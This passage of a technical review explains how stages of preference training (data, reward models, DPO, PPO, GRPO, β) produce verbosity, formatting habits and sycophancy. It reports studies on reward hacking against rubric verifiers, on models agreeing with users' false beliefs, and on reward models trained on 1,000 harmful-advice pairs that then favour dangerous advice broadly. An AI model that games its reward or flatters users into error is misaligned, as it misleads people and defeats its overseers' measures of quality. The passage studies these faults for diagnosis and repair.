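Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. They started from the list of numbers, h, that the final layer turns into a score. To find a direction for length, they averaged h over verbose answers, averaged it over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. With p as that direction, the corrected representation is

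h′ = h − (p · h)p

Suppose p · h is 40 for a verbose answer and 20 for a concise one, and the final layer subtracts 0.1 points for each unit in this direction. The verbose answer then loses two more points than the concise one. The correction sets p · h to zero for both, which removes that difference and leaves the other directions unchanged.

After this change, the DeBERTa model preferred the verbose correct solution 46.6% of the time, close to its 45.8% for the concise one. On the verbose solutions, AllenAI's model improved from 56.2% to 75.5%, and both Qwen-based models improved by about 10 points. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain was too small to rule out chance. A similar correction for uncertainty brought every model's average penalty to within 4 points of zero. Position bias fell substantially in some models and hardly at all in others.

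The corrections did little harm elsewhere. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. On ordinary GSM8K answers, the corrections noticeably helped only DeBERTa. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, and none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. In AllenAI's model, on multiple-choice arithmetic, the correction increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced agreement with helpful ones from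 96.3% to 27.6%. The researchers had no simple correction for style sensitivity either, because it is hard to separate from the content of the answer.

This helps developers distinguish faults they may be able to patch from faults that need new data or training. It doesn't show what caused a fault, because a length bias that came from bad labels could still lie along a single direction. Fein and colleagues also didn't train any policies to see which of the biases would reach users. Removing one bias can also strengthen another.

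### A thousand pairs of harmful advice

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* shows how far a reward model can generalise beyond its labels. The researchers took two of Skywork's second-generation reward models, already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained each on 1,000 more pairs about either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The harmful answers sounded reasonable. In one, a parent whose two-year-old had just had a first seizure was told that there was usually no need for emergency care.

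They trained the underlying language models either with DPO on the same pairs or with supervised fine-tuning on only the harmful answers from those pairs. All the models then judged 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, from careers to home repairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Base model | Training subject | Language model before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model after |
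|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama | Medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen | Finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen | Medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

Before the extra training, the Llama reward model had never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it preferred harmful advice in most subjects that the new pairs didn't cover. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only about 5 points, from 83.8% to 79.0% or 78.5%, and was still higher than the unmodified Qwen version's. Its safety score fell further, by 6.6 or 11.0 points, but a reader would not infer from either drop that the model had reversed its preferences about everyday advice.

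The reversal did not fully extend to eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. On these, the finance-trained Llama reward model preferred the harmful answer 36.9% of the time and the medicine-trained one 16.9%.

The comparison between reward models and language models is less direct than the table suggests. The researchers compared rewards for the reward models but average probability per token for the language models, and the language models preferred the harmful answer in about a quarter of the pairs before any training. The implicit reward would have been a fairer measure for the DPO models, since DPO trains it directly. The reward models still seem easier to reverse, but how much easier is uncertain.

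To separate the effect of harmful labels from that of narrow training, the researchers ran a control experiment. They trained the Llama reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as better. The model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs, but the sound answer's average lead shrank from about 37 points to 3. Harmful labels and politeness labels both made the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers much more alike, and the harmful labels also reversed the small difference that remained. Accuracy barely reflects a smaller lead, but a policy trained with the same β would have about a twelfth of the incentive to choose sound advice.

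The bad labels clearly set off the reversal, and deleting them would be the right repair. But the data alone does not explain the fault, because the reward model extended what it learned about money or medicine to other subjects. A developer who noticed it favouring dangerous home repairs would find no bad labels about home repairs in the new pairs. The same 1,000 pairs also had a much weaker effect on the Qwen language model. A developer who adds a small, specialised dataset should therefore retest the reward model on subjects outside it, and compare the sizes of the score differences as well as the accuracy.

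## When does the alignment objective create or enlarge the fault?

The exact solution to the alignment objective can enlarge a preference that the reward model already has, but it can't create one. If bulleted and plain answers have the same distribution of rewards, the ideal policy uses bullets exactly as often as the reference policy does. Real algorithms only approximate that solution, and some change the length of answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

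### The policy that maximises the objective

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short proof of the formula for the ideal policy used earlier. For a given prompt, that policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

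E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when the policy is π*, so no other policy can do better.

The quantity 1/β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Let g(y) be any feature of an answer, such as its word count, or a marker that is 1 if the answer has bullets and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's average under the ideal policy is

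E[g] = Σ π_ref(y) · g(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

and differentiating this with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of E[g] = E[g · r] − E[g] · E[r] = Cov(g, r)

where all the averages are over answers from the current policy. A feature therefore becomes more common for as long as the answers that have more of it tend to score higher. The reward model needn't value the feature itself. If long answers score well because they are more accurate, length will grow too.

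For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of answers, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and almost zero when p is near 0% or 100%. If the starting model hardly ever used emojis, training would spread them slowly at first, even if the reward model badly overvalued them.

### A slight preference for bullet points

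Suppose people choose the bulleted version of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly scores the bulleted version log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, higher. If the starting model uses bullets in 30% of its answers, ideal training multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer, initially 3 to 7, by exp(0.20/β).

The share of bulleted answers rises to 34% when β is 1 and the multiplier is 1.22, and to 76% when β is 0.1 and the multiplier is 7.4. Without the lead, the multiplier is 1 for any β.

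| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model is neutral | 30% | 30% |
| Reward model prefers bullets by 0.20 points | 34% | 76% |

There is no natural way to divide the 46-point rise in the 76% policy between the two stages, because the rise depends on both the lead and the low β. Correcting the reward model would remove all 46 points, and raising β to 1 would remove 42 while leaving the reward model as it was, so the two effects add up to 88 points. A developer can still choose between the repairs by comparing their drawbacks. Raising β would also limit every useful change that the policy would learn from the reward model.

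Whether 76% is a fault is debatable. If the starting model had used bullets half the time, a β of 1 would have given 55%, matching people's votes. With a smaller β, the policy uses bullets more often than people voted for them, and as β approaches zero, it uses them every time. That maximises average reward, but it always gives the minority the format they like less.

Best-of-n sampling can be just as extreme, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If the candidates are otherwise equally good, it returns a bulleted answer whenever at least one candidate has bullets. With four candidates, that happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and with 16 it happens more than 99% of the time. A lead of 0.001 points would have the same effect as a lead of 0.20. Real candidates differ in quality too, so a tiny lead would usually change which one is chosen only when the top candidates are otherwise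 nearly tied.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Models often become more sycophantic after training on preferences, meaning they more readily agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues use the covariance result to explain why. Gentle optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and rarer if they score lower.

To see how often each case arises, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored the answers with three public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

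They then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, and applied best-of-n to fresh answers from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. So the reward model's scores predicted the direction of the change, at least for best-of-n. They also found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. That is weaker evidence, because they didn't train the model themselves and its reward may have differed from the ones they tested.

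The agreeing and correcting answers came from different system instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to a warmer or more confident tone. The researchers didn't control for length either. All three reward models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and newer ones might favour agreement less often.

When β is small, average rewards can also be a wrong guide to which kind of answer will become more common. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of the correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. The ideal policy weights each kind of answer by its average value of exp(r/β). With β at 1, those averages are 2.7 for agreement and 1.6 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. With β at 0.1, they are about 22,000 and 48.5 million, and agreement almost disappears because the few corrections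 that score 2 raise the average for correction so much. A tester who expects a low β should look at the highest scores of each kind as well as the averages.

The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win can mislead in a similar way. If 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall. Yet their average reward is 0.09 points lower than that of the corrections, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns a very low score to answers that almost always lose.

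Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers whenever the user is wrong. If every agreeing answer scored higher than every correcting answer by the same amount, the penalty would equal that amount. They haven't trained a policy with this penalty. Doing so would require an automatic detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

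### How DPO doubled the length of answers

DPO has turned small differences in the data into large differences in the policy. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter language models on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The researchers tried β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the answers were longer at the smaller values.

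From the bullet-point arithmetic, we would expect a slight preference and a small β to produce growth like this. But DPO may add some length of its own. It trains on a fixed set of answers, so nothing in the data corrects the policy once its answers are longer than any in that set, and Park and colleagues link the growth to this kind of extrapolation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. The implicit reward sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. If training raises each log-ratio by 0.01, a 300-token answer gains 3 and a 100-token answer gains 1, before multiplying by β. The paper's modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

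Neither paper cleanly separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. The labels Park and colleagues used slightly favoured longer answers, so their result doesn't show that DPO would lengthen answers if the labels were neutral.

Their remedy charges α points for each token. Working through the derivation of DPO with this charge included gives

loss = −log σ(β · log-ratio(chosen) − β · log-ratio(rejected) + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

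Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. Length gives the chosen answer a lead of 0.2 points before the policy learns anything, so the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the policy has to learn more to make up the 0.2 points.

With the length penalty, the models' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. Park and colleagues then compared models trained with the penalty to models trained with a large β whose answers were equally long. The models with the penalty won more often against the dataset's preferred answers, by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. They had also moved further from the reference policy. So the penalty let the developer restrain length without also restraining everything else, as raising β would have done.

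### A division by length in GRPO

GRPO offers a cleaner example because researchers often use it with rewards that depend only on whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way, wrote longer and longer answers during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, to a term in the GRPO formula.

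GRPO compares each answer with its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, which amounts to dividing the advantage by the answer's length. The table shows the resulting weight on each token when the advantage is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

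| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.0100 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong answer | −0.0100 | −0.0025 |

The objective reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. A policy that can't solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by writing more, even though a wrong answer of any length gets zero reward.

Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It triples the differences in reward if one answer in eight is correct, but only doubles them if half are.

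The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers got longer in both runs while the reward was rising. Once the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. Both runs used the same reward function, so the extra length came from the algorithm.

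The same fault turned up in code for PPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did. A developer who switched from GRPO to one of these to test whether the algorithm was causing the problem would have kept the fault and might have blamed the reward model.

### How much does the division matter?

Later work suggests that the effect is often small. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct and wrong answers push in opposite directions and roughly balance within a step of GRPO. The imbalance is more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates per whole answer instead of per token. The division favours shorter answers when most are correct and longer ones when most are wrong.

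*Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the steps of a solution, concludes that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are already longer than the wrong ones. This is the covariance result applied to a group of sampled answers. The sum of each answer's advantage times its length is positive exactly when the higher-scoring answers are longer. This sum assumes that every token gets its answer's full advantage, which is true of Dr. GRPO. Dividing by length breaks that assumption, so the two analyses needn't conflict.

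Measurements of the effect are difficult to interpret because hard questions call for longer answers and also produce more mistakes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that, with GRPO's averaging, a small Qwen model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones, but the difficulty of the questions could explain that. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones averaged 212 both times. Liu and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the rise is only 5% and was measured on 100 problems.

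Removing the division may improve only length. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain in performance from replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO.

Answers can also become too short. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained a model that handles images and text, and its answers became shorter and often incomplete while its accuracy reward kept rising. They stopped the decline by penalising wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct one in the group. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO and grew without limit under a richer reward with no length penalty. A developer therefore can't tell from the algorithm alone whether answers will get shorter or longer.

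### When more reward means worse answers

Over-optimisation happens when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by training a policy against one reward model and using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation moves the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

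The covariance result gives an exact condition for the decline. As 1/β increases, true quality rises as long as better answers tend to receive higher rewards among those the policy currently writes. It peaks when the covariance between quality and reward reaches zero, and falls once the covariance turns negative. Differences in length could produce this pattern. Early in training, answers may differ mainly in how much of the question they cover, and the reward model rightly prefers the fuller ones. Once nearly all answers cover everything, the remaining differences in length are mostly padding, so a reward model that still prefers longer answers would tend to favor worse ones.

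If g is the learned reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. So under the ideal policy, the learned reward never falls, however bad the answers become, and a developer who watches only that number won't know when to stop.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports this pattern with rubric-based rewards. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers.

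With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, the training reward kept rising, but the reward assigned by three stronger models rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose from 0.21 to a peak of 0.29 at step 200 and ended at 0.28. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited between checkpoints, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Using a more accurate verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, largely prevented the decline, and the policy finished at 0.32 on HealthBench.

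Even with the better verifier, the trained medical policy's answers were worse than the original model's in important ways. Judges who had the rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.1 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

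The rubrics may explain this. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more of the inclusion criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had almost no relation to whether they met the avoidance criteria.

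Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They used only one random seed for each training set-up, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. They also told the judges without rubrics to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, which may have increased the preference for the original model. Reweighting the rubrics and training again would be a direct test. If the weighting caused the growth in length, shifting weight towards criteria about what to avoid should reduce that growth.

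### Varying β, the algorithm and the reward

If the rest of an answer doesn't affect the reward model's lead for a feature, ideal training makes the log-odds of that feature rise linearly with 1/β, with a slope equal to the lead. In the bullet-point example, β values of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 should give shares of 34%, 46% and 76%. If the trained policies come close to these figures, the lead measured in the reward model is enough to explain the habit. If bullets appear in 60% of answers when β is 1, something other than the lead is adding them.

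The size of the change matters more than its direction, because a larger β restrains any departure from the reference policy, whatever caused it. For instance, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that answers stay short when training with rubrics uses larger KL penalties. Larger penalties would probably keep answers short whether the extra length came from the rubrics or from a division by length in the code.

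A developer can separate those causes by changing the algorithm while keeping the same reward model and prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. If the answers then stop getting longer, the old algorithm was contributing to the growth. The developer should read the loss function in the code before switching, since the PPO implementations had the same fault as GRPO.

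Best-of-n is a useful comparison because it involves no training. It multiplies an answer's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With n = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking is almost never selected. If best-of-n also selects longer answers, the reward model scores them higher, whether or not they are better. If only the trained policy's answers get longer, the training algorithm is the more likely cause. The comparison is fairest when both methods reach a similar average reward, because stronger optimisation enlarges any bias.

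A developer can also train on a reward that is known to ignore length, such as an automatic check of correctness, and track the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. Correct answers may really need to be longer, so the developer should run GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the same check and compare the two. A run on random rewards is also useful because it shows how much a policy changes when the reward carries no information, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which models improved substantially on spurious rewards. But random rewards would miss the fault that Liu and colleagues found, because every answer would be as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one, and the uneven pushes on long and short answers would cancel out on average.

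## What do experiments that change one stage at a time show?

To find out which stage causes a habit, researchers can train two policies whose pipelines differ at only one stage, then compare how often each shows the habit. The starting model, the prompts and the amount of training have to stay the same. If only the reward model changes and the answers get longer, the reward model caused the difference.

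Keeping the settings the same doesn't always make training runs comparable, because a reward model with more widely spread scores has the same effect as a smaller β. The result also holds only for the settings tested, because a slight bias can be harmless at a high β but conspicuous at a low one.

### Length on three datasets

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) used three collections of preference data. WebGPT has people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack has answers to technical questions, with upvotes in place of judgements. RLCD has conversations in which a language model was told to be unhelpful when writing the rejected answers. The researchers trained a reward model on each collection and then trained a policy against it with PPO, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

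All three policies wrote longer answers than the models they started from. To see how much of the extra reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and score 0, and half are long and score 1. After training, 90% are long, and both kinds score 0.1 higher than before. The average reward has risen by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.0, but answers of the same length score only 0.1 higher, so 20% of the increase is not due to length.

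The actual shares were 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The 2% is shaky because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the starting model's, so few groups contained both. With triple the KL penalty, the share on WebGPT was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. The measure also can't separate padding from thoroughness, since a fuller answer counts as a gain from length.

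Next the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
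| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. By this measure, policies trained with the learned reward models showed no clear advantage over policies rewarded only for token count.

Length alone doesn't explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target by describing things more fully. When they removed the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD got even longer and won less often. Training on length therefore changed the answers in other ways too, and an equal win rate doesn't prove that a policy trained on the learned reward learned only to write longer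 answers.

### Was the reward model the main source?

The researchers then varied PPO and the reward model separately. The table gives the average length of the answers in tokens.

| Pipeline | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO, KL penalty tripled | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| PPO, rewards rescaled | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Reward model from length-balanced data | no result | 148 | 82 |
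| Reward model from data with mismatched pairs added | 139 | 256 | 112 |

The researchers also tried penalising length directly and leaving long answers out of training, but each stopped PPO from learning on two of the three datasets. No change to PPO brought answer length all the way back to the starting model's. They concluded that the reward models were the main source of the problem.

Their second reason was that the labels favoured length only slightly, while the reward models' scores correlated strongly with it. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlations between reward and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. These two kinds of number aren't comparable, so they don't show that the reward models exaggerated the preference. A reward model that had learned a very slight preference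 for length and nothing else would have a correlation of 1. The high correlation for WebGPT may mainly reflect how little else that reward model had learned, since it judged only 61.5% of test pairs correctly.

The lengths in the table don't all support the conclusion. On WebGPT, standard PPO added 130 tokens, and tripling the KL penalty removed 110 of them, more than either reward-model change that gave a result. On Stack, the changes to PPO removed at most 8 tokens, while balancing the reward model's data took the answers to 55 tokens below the starting length. The most effective repair therefore depended on the dataset. (Since a larger KL penalty restrains any habit, its success on WebGPT doesn't make PPO the culprit.)

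In one side experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness data, where short refusals often do well. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it didn't lengthen the answers, so PPO doesn't lengthen answers under every reward. But this experiment changed the labels as well as the reward model. In another, they trained policies with DPO on the original three datasets, and the answers grew to 164, 248 and 68 tokens. The growth therefore didn't require a separate reward model, though it was smaller on every dataset than under PPO.

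### Balanced data and easy examples

To balance the data, the researchers discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. On WebGPT and Stack, this brought the correlation between reward and length to about −0.1. Accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, which is barely better than guessing, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. Some of that loss may have come from having fewer pairs. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. This is the study's best evidence that a reward model can learn a length bias from labels with no overall preference for length.

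Each mismatched pair in the table combines a prompt's own answer, marked as preferred, with an answer to a different prompt. Adding these pairs lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. The policies' answers were shorter than under standard PPO only on WebGPT, and on RLCD they were longer.

To look for an explanation in how the reward models learned, the researchers trained them for five passes over the data and tracked how much higher the preferred answer scored than the rejected one in each pair. Most of the differences stayed near zero. When a reward model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred, has a disproportionate effect on training.

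The confidence scores come from the biased model, so a reward model that had learned to favour length in some other way would produce the same pattern. Retraining on different pairs is a better test. Using roughly half of the data, with a focus on low-confidence pairs, lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. The easy pairs seem to explain some of the bias on Stack and little of it on the other two datasets.

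Later work has partly confirmed these results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for a standard reward model, even though its training data had no explicit preference for length. The best correction it compared lowered this only to 0.47. But the 2023 diagnosis may not apply to the newer reward models that penalise padding.

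### A few hundred pairs that favour lists

Zhang and colleagues followed formatting from the data through the reward model to the policy. They first tested existing judges on 200 counterfactual pairs per format, made by removing the format from answers that had it. The table shows how often four of the judges preferred the formatted version, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
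|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

OffsetBias, the corrected version of FsfairX, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. ArmoRM had no preference for or against list formatting, yet the Skywork labels, most of which came from ArmoRM, favoured structured answers. ArmoRM may have been responding to something else about those answers.

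Zhang and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3 8B. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and deleted every pair containing the format they were testing. They supplemented this baseline with small numbers of pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting.

| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
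|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to 500 pairs at most, and the 0.14% to 100. So few pairs could have such a large effect because their answers differed only in format, so the reward model had no other way to fit them, and because the deletions had left no counterexamples. Ordinary data include pairs in which the list loses, so the same number of pairs might have much less effect there. The experiment still shows that a small, consistent group of labels can create a bias.

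In another comparison from the same study, changing either the data or the training repaired the same fault, so a successful repair does not establish which stage caused it. A reward model trained on all of UltraFeedback preferred bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair with either format brought these to 49% and 52.5%. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same result (50.5% and 53%) by keeping all the data and changing the training. Their reward model learned two scores, one for whatever went with formatting and one for quality, and they used only the quality score. This model also did better on RewardBench's harder chat questions than the one trained after deletion (72.8% against 64.4%), since deletion had removed 57% of the training pairs.

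### From the reward model to the policy

In the first policy experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers to each prompt, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. They did this with four reward models and kept everything else the same. One reward model was the baseline, and the other three were biased towards bold text, towards lists, and towards both.

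The starting model already used a lot of formatting, and all four policies used more. The bold-biased reward model led to more bold text than the baseline did, so some of the increase came from the added pairs. But the baseline also increased the use of lists, although it had been neutral about them in the counterfactual test. Answers with lists may have scored higher because they were fuller, which by the covariance formula would be enough to make lists more common. Comparing the average rewards of the starting model's answers with and without lists would test this.

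Best-of-n sampling had a similar but milder effect. When the reward model was biased towards both formats, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

To compare algorithms, Zhang and colleagues switched to a starting model that used much less formatting. They kept the reward model that was biased towards both formats and gave each algorithm about 60,000 prompts. Online DPO ran in three rounds, each using new answers from the latest policy.

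| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

With the same reward model, the choice of algorithm changed the result for bold text by more than 20 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sampling new answers during training. Offline DPO learns only from the starting model's answers, hardly any of which had bold text. An online method can sample and reward more bold answers as they become more common.

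The algorithms also differed in how strongly they kept the policy near its starting point. Online DPO replaced the reference policy after every round, so the penalty no longer applied to drift from earlier rounds. PPO used an initial KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Either difference could have increased bold text even without fresh sampling. Running online DPO with the original reference policy throughout would show how much of the increase remains.

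### Which stage matters most for benchmark scores?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied more stages than either of these studies. It started from Tülu 2 13B and measured average scores on 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| What changed | Alternatives | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
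| Algorithm | DPO or PPO, on five datasets | PPO 0.7 points higher on average |
| Reward model | Four, of two sizes and with two sets of training data | From 61.6 to 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | General prompts, or a mix with more mathematics and code | The mix 0.3 to 0.7 points lower |

In these experiments, preference data affected scores the most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. But this ranking depends on the alternatives tested at each stage. Fourteen datasets of very uneven quality will produce a wider range of scores than two reasonably good algorithms. Including a deliberately bad reward model would have moved the reward model up the ranking.

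The study did partly cross two stages by running both algorithms on the same five datasets. PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety on average, but nearly all of that came from one dataset. On votes from the 2023 Chatbot Arena, DPO cut the starting model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO cut it only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms were within a point of each other, so an experiment on any one of those four would have found that the choice of algorithm made little or no difference to safety.

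Ivison and colleagues also found that the best β depended on the reward model. As β fell, overall scores dropped sharply with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up and even improved with the 70-billion-parameter one. They used a β of 0.05 for the smaller reward models and 0.0325 for the larger ones. Comparing them all at a single β would have favoured one size or the other.

These results don't show which stages contribute most to verbosity or bullet points, because Ivison and colleagues measured benchmark performance. A change in the data could raise every score without changing the formatting, or the reverse.

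### Changing only the answers in the data

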